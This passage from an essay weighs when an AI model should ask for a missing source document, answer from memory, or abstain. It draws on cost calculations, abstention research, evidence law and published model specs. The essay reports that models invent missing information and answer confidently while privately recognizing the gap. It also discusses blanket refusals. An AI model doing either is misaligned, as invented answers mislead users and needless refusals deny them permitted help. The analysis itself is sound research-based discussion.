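| Cost of a wrong verdict (*L*) | $2,000 | $10 |
| Expected saving, *q*(*e*₁ − *e*₂)*L* | $240 | $0.30 |
| Cost of asking (*C*) | $20 | $1 |
| Better choice | Ask | Answer |

The model has equally little information in both cases. For the weekend reader, asking would be worthwhile only if a bad tip did more than about $33 worth of harm. Someone who had recently lost a relative to suicide might put the harm of an unexpected chapter 31 far above that, but the model wouldn't have that information unless the reader mentioned it.

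People will disagree most about *L*, because the loss can fall on different people. Students lose something to read when a district removes a harmless book, and an employee may face a disciplinary hearing if it keeps a prohibited one. A district that counts only its own penalties has no reason to spend $20 finding out that a book is harmless.

The formula also assumes that a model will answer even if it asks for the source and doesn't get it. The model could instead abstain and leave the decision to the librarian, who would then have to read the book. Suppose this costs $150, including the cost of the librarian's occasional mistakes.

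| What the model does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Answers from the title | $400 |
| Asks, and answers from the title if no text arrives | $180 |
| Abstains at once | $150 |
| Asks, and abstains if no text arrives | $130 |

When nobody can supply the text, *q* is zero and asking for it is pointless. Answering is still unsafe, since abstaining would save $250 here.

### Why a model's own estimate is unreliable

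In the librarian's case, asking is worthwhile as long as *e*₁ is above 6.25%. The true figure is 20%, so the model could underestimate it considerably and still ask. But suppose the model recognizes the title from the parents' group's mistaken list and puts its chance of being wrong at 5%. It then calculates an expected saving of zero and answers without asking. The real error rate for this book is probably well above 20%, because what the model remembers is false.

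The experiments on familiar names suggest that models do err in this direction, since recognizing a name can stop a model from saying "I don't know" even when it lacks the fact. In the September 2026 tests with missing pictures or text, models also rarely predicted that the missing input would change their answer.

A little relevant material can make a model less likely to abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared how often models abstained with and without passages from a search system. With passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is welcome, because many of the passages contained the answer and overall performance improved. But when the passages did not contain enough information, the models tended to give wrong answers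 more often than they abstained. A model that has found two reviews of *The Ferry at Low Water* could therefore be less likely to ask for the novel than one that has not searched.

Joren and colleagues call a passage *sufficient context* for a question if someone could construct a plausible answer from the information in it. A passage that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille settles it. Likewise, a review that gives Tess's age is sufficient for a question about her age but not for one about suicide.

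Models were fairly good at applying this definition when that was the whole task. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. This is the model whose abstentions fell sharply when it had passages to answer from. The two tests used different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can detect a gap when asked about it directly and still answer as if the gap weren't there. A user can therefore first ask whether the material supplied is enough to decide the question, and only then ask for the verdict.

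The definition has two weaknesses when the question is about a whole document. First, it deliberately counts a passage as sufficient even if its answer is wrong. A newspaper article that lists *The Ferry at Low Water* for sexual content is sufficient context for the question "Does it contain sexual content?" Anyone checking for sufficiency therefore also needs to check whether the material is the document itself or a secondary description.

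The other weakness is in checking that something is absent from a text. To save computation, Joren and colleagues also used a smaller model that split long material into pieces of 1,600 tokens and judged the whole sufficient if any one piece was. This works for finding Tess's age, but it can't confirm that a novel has no sex scene, because one piece doesn't show what is in the others.

Abstaining every time the context is insufficient would also discard correct answers. The leading models in the study were right in 35% to 62% of such cases, mostly because they already knew the answer, and sometimes because a yes-or-no question is easy to guess. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence and abstaining when the combined score was low. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%,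 although it did not help one small model on the hardest questions. Training a model on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

*AbstentionBench* comes closer to the case of a missing document. For part of the test, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, much as a failed upload leaves only "assess the attached chapter". Across the whole benchmark, two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, and they often made up the missing information. Some expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but don't indicate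 this in their answers.

The 24% comes from only two models, both now old, and OpenAI's later reasoning model gpt-5-thinking did better on the same benchmark than its predecessor. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which reasons for longer will be more likely to ask for missing information. When the researchers added a *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions to a model) that described when not to answer, the models abstained more often without many needless refusals. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

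A developer could also avoid relying on the model's estimate by running closed-book and open-book tests on recent novels, private contracts or new papers. The tests would give an average *e*₁ and *e*₂ for each kind of document, and the product could prompt the user for the text whenever the formula shows it is needed. *The Ferry at Low Water* would then count as an ordinary recent novel, however familiar its title. The averages would hide differences within each group, but a list printed in a newspaper wouldn't lower them.

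### The original document in court

Under American evidence law, a party who wants to prove what a contract says must normally produce it, even if a witness is certain they remember the wording. Under Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an original is "required in order to prove its content" unless another rule or a federal statute provides otherwise (govinfo, *Rule 1002. Requirement of the Original*, 2015).

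The rule applies only to proving what a document contains. By analogy, if a parent asked about *The Ferry at Low Water*, a model could name the publisher without having the novel, but would need the novel to say what happens in chapter 31.

Copies are normally acceptable. The University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)* includes Rule 1003, which admits a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair. A duplicate must come from a process that accurately reproduces the original. An ordinary PDF of a contract would meet that standard, but a file that ends after clause 10 would not. Nor would a novel that a model recites from its weights, because nobody could tell which parts the model had invented unless they compared it with a real copy.

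Rule 1004 (printed on Justia's US Code page *Rule 1006*) lists four situations in which a party can use evidence other than the original to prove a document's contents. Some of these exceptions suit a model better than others.

| Exception in Rule 1004 | Does it suit a model? |
|---|---|
| All the originals are lost or destroyed, and the party relying on other evidence didn't cause this in bad faith | Yes. Reviews may be all that remains of an out-of-print book |
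| No available judicial process can obtain an original | Partly. A model can ask, but can't order anyone to hand over a text |
| The opposing party had the original, knew that its contents would be at issue, and failed to produce it | Rarely. Most requests to a model have no opposing party |
| The document is not closely related to a controlling issue | Yes. The weekend reading tip is of this kind |

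The bad-faith condition matters for contested books. A campaigner who owns the novel but gives the model only the list shouldn't benefit from an exception meant for people who have lost the original.

UNC School of Government's *Other Evidence of Contents [Rule 1004]* describes how North Carolina's courts have applied the state's version of the rule. In a 1994 case against Volvo, the plaintiff wanted to prove the terms of a written warranty, but the warranty was in the owner's manual, which was in the car when it was repossessed. The court noted that the rule would normally require the document, but the exceptions would probably let the plaintiff prove the terms in other ways. A tenant who asks a model for help with a lease is in much the same position if the landlord has the only copy. The model can reason from the tenant's emails and rent receipts, as long as the tenant knows that the lease's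 terms might be different.

Another exception, Rule 1006, lets a party prove the contents of very long records with a summary, provided the other side can examine the records. The same condition would improve many AI summaries of contracts or books, because a summary is much safer when the reader can open the original at the relevant page.

The exceptions only make a recollection admissible. The other side can still cross-examine the witness, and the judge or jury can give the recollection little weight. A parent who gets a confident account of a novel from a chatbot has no opposing lawyer to check whether it came from the book. This is a reason to apply the exceptions more strictly to models than courts apply them to people, at least when the model's judgment will affect someone else.

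Courts insist on the original partly because a trial is already slow and expensive, so producing one more document is a small burden compared with what is at stake. In this respect the analogy fails for most questions to a chatbot, which are more like conversation, where demanding originals would be absurd.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. It reorganized the document around five values in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. One of the five values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that reviewed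 a manuscript it never received would be untruthful about all three.

The guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec on when to ask is close to the decision rule. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, a model should state its assumption or ask a question when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Answering the question takes no longer than it would for any other bill, but a mistake could now send the money to a fraudster.

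KIberblick also quotes a principle that a model should not use context "merely because it is available" but should weigh its usefulness against risks, such as the context being outdated or misunderstood. The principle covers tool results as well as memories of earlier conversations, so it would apply to a search about the novel that finds only the parents' list.

An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), included two examples relevant to missing or misleading evidence. In one, a developer has set the model up to check computer data for errors, and the user only says hello. The approved reply invites the user to paste the data. In the other, the model grades the same mathematical proof twice with different students' names attached. Giving one student 5 and the other 4.5 breaks the Spec, because only the name has changed. A model that rates a novel one point lower when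 it can see the title makes the same mistake, although the Spec's example was about fairness to people.

The same version also told models to give legal information without definitive advice, and to suggest a qualified professional where appropriate. This helps the bakery owner, but it doesn't replace asking for the contract, because a model could recommend a lawyer and still misstate the liability limit.

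These documents describe what OpenAI wants, which isn't always what its models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In tests OpenAI described on its alignment blog before the October revision, its later GPT-5 models had overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover the whole Spec, so a model could score well and still handle missing files badly.

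In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the advice to seek clarification where needed but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Changed bank details are an easy case, while a hurried parent who names a fairly well-known novel and wants a yes or no is a harder one. Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. A model trained on character has more freedom to treat the librarian and the weekend reader differently, but its choice depends even more on its own sense of what it knows.

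### Refusing without the text

The strictest policy is for the model to give no verdict on any document it doesn't have. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own error rate. Software can check whether a file has arrived, and a school board or a court can check afterwards whether the model followed the rule.

Insisting on the source suits private contracts best, because a user who is refused an answer misses little more than a guess about standard terms. It also suits papers published after the model's training, which the model can't remember and the user often already has as a PDF. For a contested book, it makes sense when the verdict could lead to the book's removal. Mason City's staff could have asked readers to check the books on ChatGPT's shortlist before announcing anything.

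A blanket refusal treats the weekend reader like the librarian. People who get refusals for harmless questions will probably move to a chatbot that answers, or paste in a single page to satisfy the rule. Whether the model refuses should therefore depend on what the person wants to do with the answer, and its request for text should be specific. "Please send the signed agreement and any later amendments" is more useful than "I can't help without more information", and it also prevents the model from judging an outdated version.

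### Answering and stating the basis

Under a more permissive policy, the model answers but explains what its answer is based on. The reader gets help immediately and can decide how much to trust the answer. In a good reply about a contested book, the model might explain that nobody supplied the novel, that it found two newspaper articles about a list, and that neither article quotes a scene.

A model can report reliably on only some of the sources behind its judgment. The software around it records which files were attached and which pages a search tool opened, and the model can state these facts accurately if the software passes that record on. A developer can therefore guarantee a statement such as "no book was attached." But the model usually can't tell whether something it learned in training came from a novel or a review, so a claim like "I remember this from the book" should be distrusted.

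Readers may also ignore the label. In the librarian's case, answering from the title cost $400 on average, and asking first reduced this to $180. To do as well as asking, a label would have to prevent 55% of the losses from wrong answers. A label that appears under every reply is unlikely to prevent that much, because readers learn to skip it. A label that identifies the missing part, such as "I have no information about the last ten chapters", is more likely to.

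For a new paper, this policy works well if the model has the abstract and says only what an abstract can support. It can describe the question and the claimed result without commenting on the methods. For a contract, it is the weakest of the four policies. If the bakery owner reads "the limit is probably a year's fees, but I haven't seen clause 14", they are likely to remember the limit as £24,000, when it is actually £2,000.

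### Fetching the text first

A model with the right tools can look for the document itself, so the user doesn't have to supply it. This works best for new papers, since many are free online and the model can check for a correction or retraction in the same search. A company's own assistant may have access to the folder of signed contracts, where it should look for amendments as well as the original agreement.

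A search for a novel in copyright will mostly return descriptions of the book, and the results from Joren and colleagues suggest that these could make the model more likely to answer. A failed search may therefore be worse than no search. Developers could reduce this risk by having the software compare the retrieved file's title page, length and final page with a library catalogue to confirm that the file is the book. If the check fails, the model should treat the book as missing, even if the tool opened many pages about it.

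Fetching the source also takes time and money, and the tool may find a draft or the wrong edition. These drawbacks are easy to justify when a district is deciding whether to remove a book, but not when someone is choosing what to read at the weekend.

### Answering freely about well-known works

A model's recall of the most famous works, such as *Hamlet*, is good enough for most conversation, so users should not have to upload a copy. Asking for one would annoy them and improve the answer very little.

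How famous a work has to be before a model can judge it from memory depends on the stakes. With the librarian's numbers, the text is worth requesting if it lowers the error rate by more than 1.25 percentage points, so recall would have to be almost as good as reading. With the weekend reader's numbers, the text would have to lower the error rate by 50 points, so the model can answer without it about practically any book it knows something about.

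Letting a model answer from memory because a title is well known is most dangerous with contested books, since the dispute itself can make the title well known. Developers could guard against this by testing the model's recall of the middle and end of a book, and letting it answer without the source only if it scores nearly as well from memory as it does with the text. The model would fail this test on any private contract, though it might pass on a standard software licence if the user names the version. It would also fail on a new paper, and even a famous old paper would need to be checked for retraction.

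### When nobody can supply the text

Copyright, length and secrecy can each keep a text away from a model, and they call for different remedies.

A school library may own only a printed copy of *The Ferry at Low Water* and have no file it is allowed to upload. The model can still help by turning its uncertain memories into things for the librarian to check. It could tell the librarian that some sources mention sexual content, that none gives a page, and that reviews often leave out the end of a novel. The librarian could then read the last quarter with particular care. If the model's memory is wrong, the librarian wastes some reading time, but the library doesn't lose a book because of the error. Someone still has to read the whole novel if the question is about its dominant theme.

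Most books now fit in a context window, so length is a weaker reason than it used to be for not reading the whole text. It is still a real obstacle when there are thousands of documents, as with the 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. An extract may be good enough to decide which of those contracts a person should examine first, because a mistake only changes the order of the queue, but it isn't good enough to decide which ones to cancel. *L* is higher for the second decision, so a system should fetch the complete contract before making it, even if it has already produced an answer from the first few pages.

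Secrecy is the hardest obstacle, because the person asking may have the document but be unable to share it. A confidentiality clause might prevent the bakery owner from uploading the whole contract to an outside service. The owner could run a model on the bakery's own computer, or remove the names and prices and supply the rest, though the prices should stay if the question is about money. Often the owner can check the contract without sharing it. The model can explain that the contract probably limits the supplier's liability, suggest searching for words such as "liability" and "aggregate", and ask what period the clause mentions. The owner can then type "one month", which reveals almost nothing about the supplier and corrects the answer by £22,000.

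A scientist reviewing an unpublished paper may also be barred from sharing it with a model. The model can still suggest questions for the reviewer to check against the manuscript, such as whether the numbers in the abstract match the results and whether the text describes the same trend as the tables. The reviewer makes the comparisons, so the model doesn't have to guess what the paper contains.
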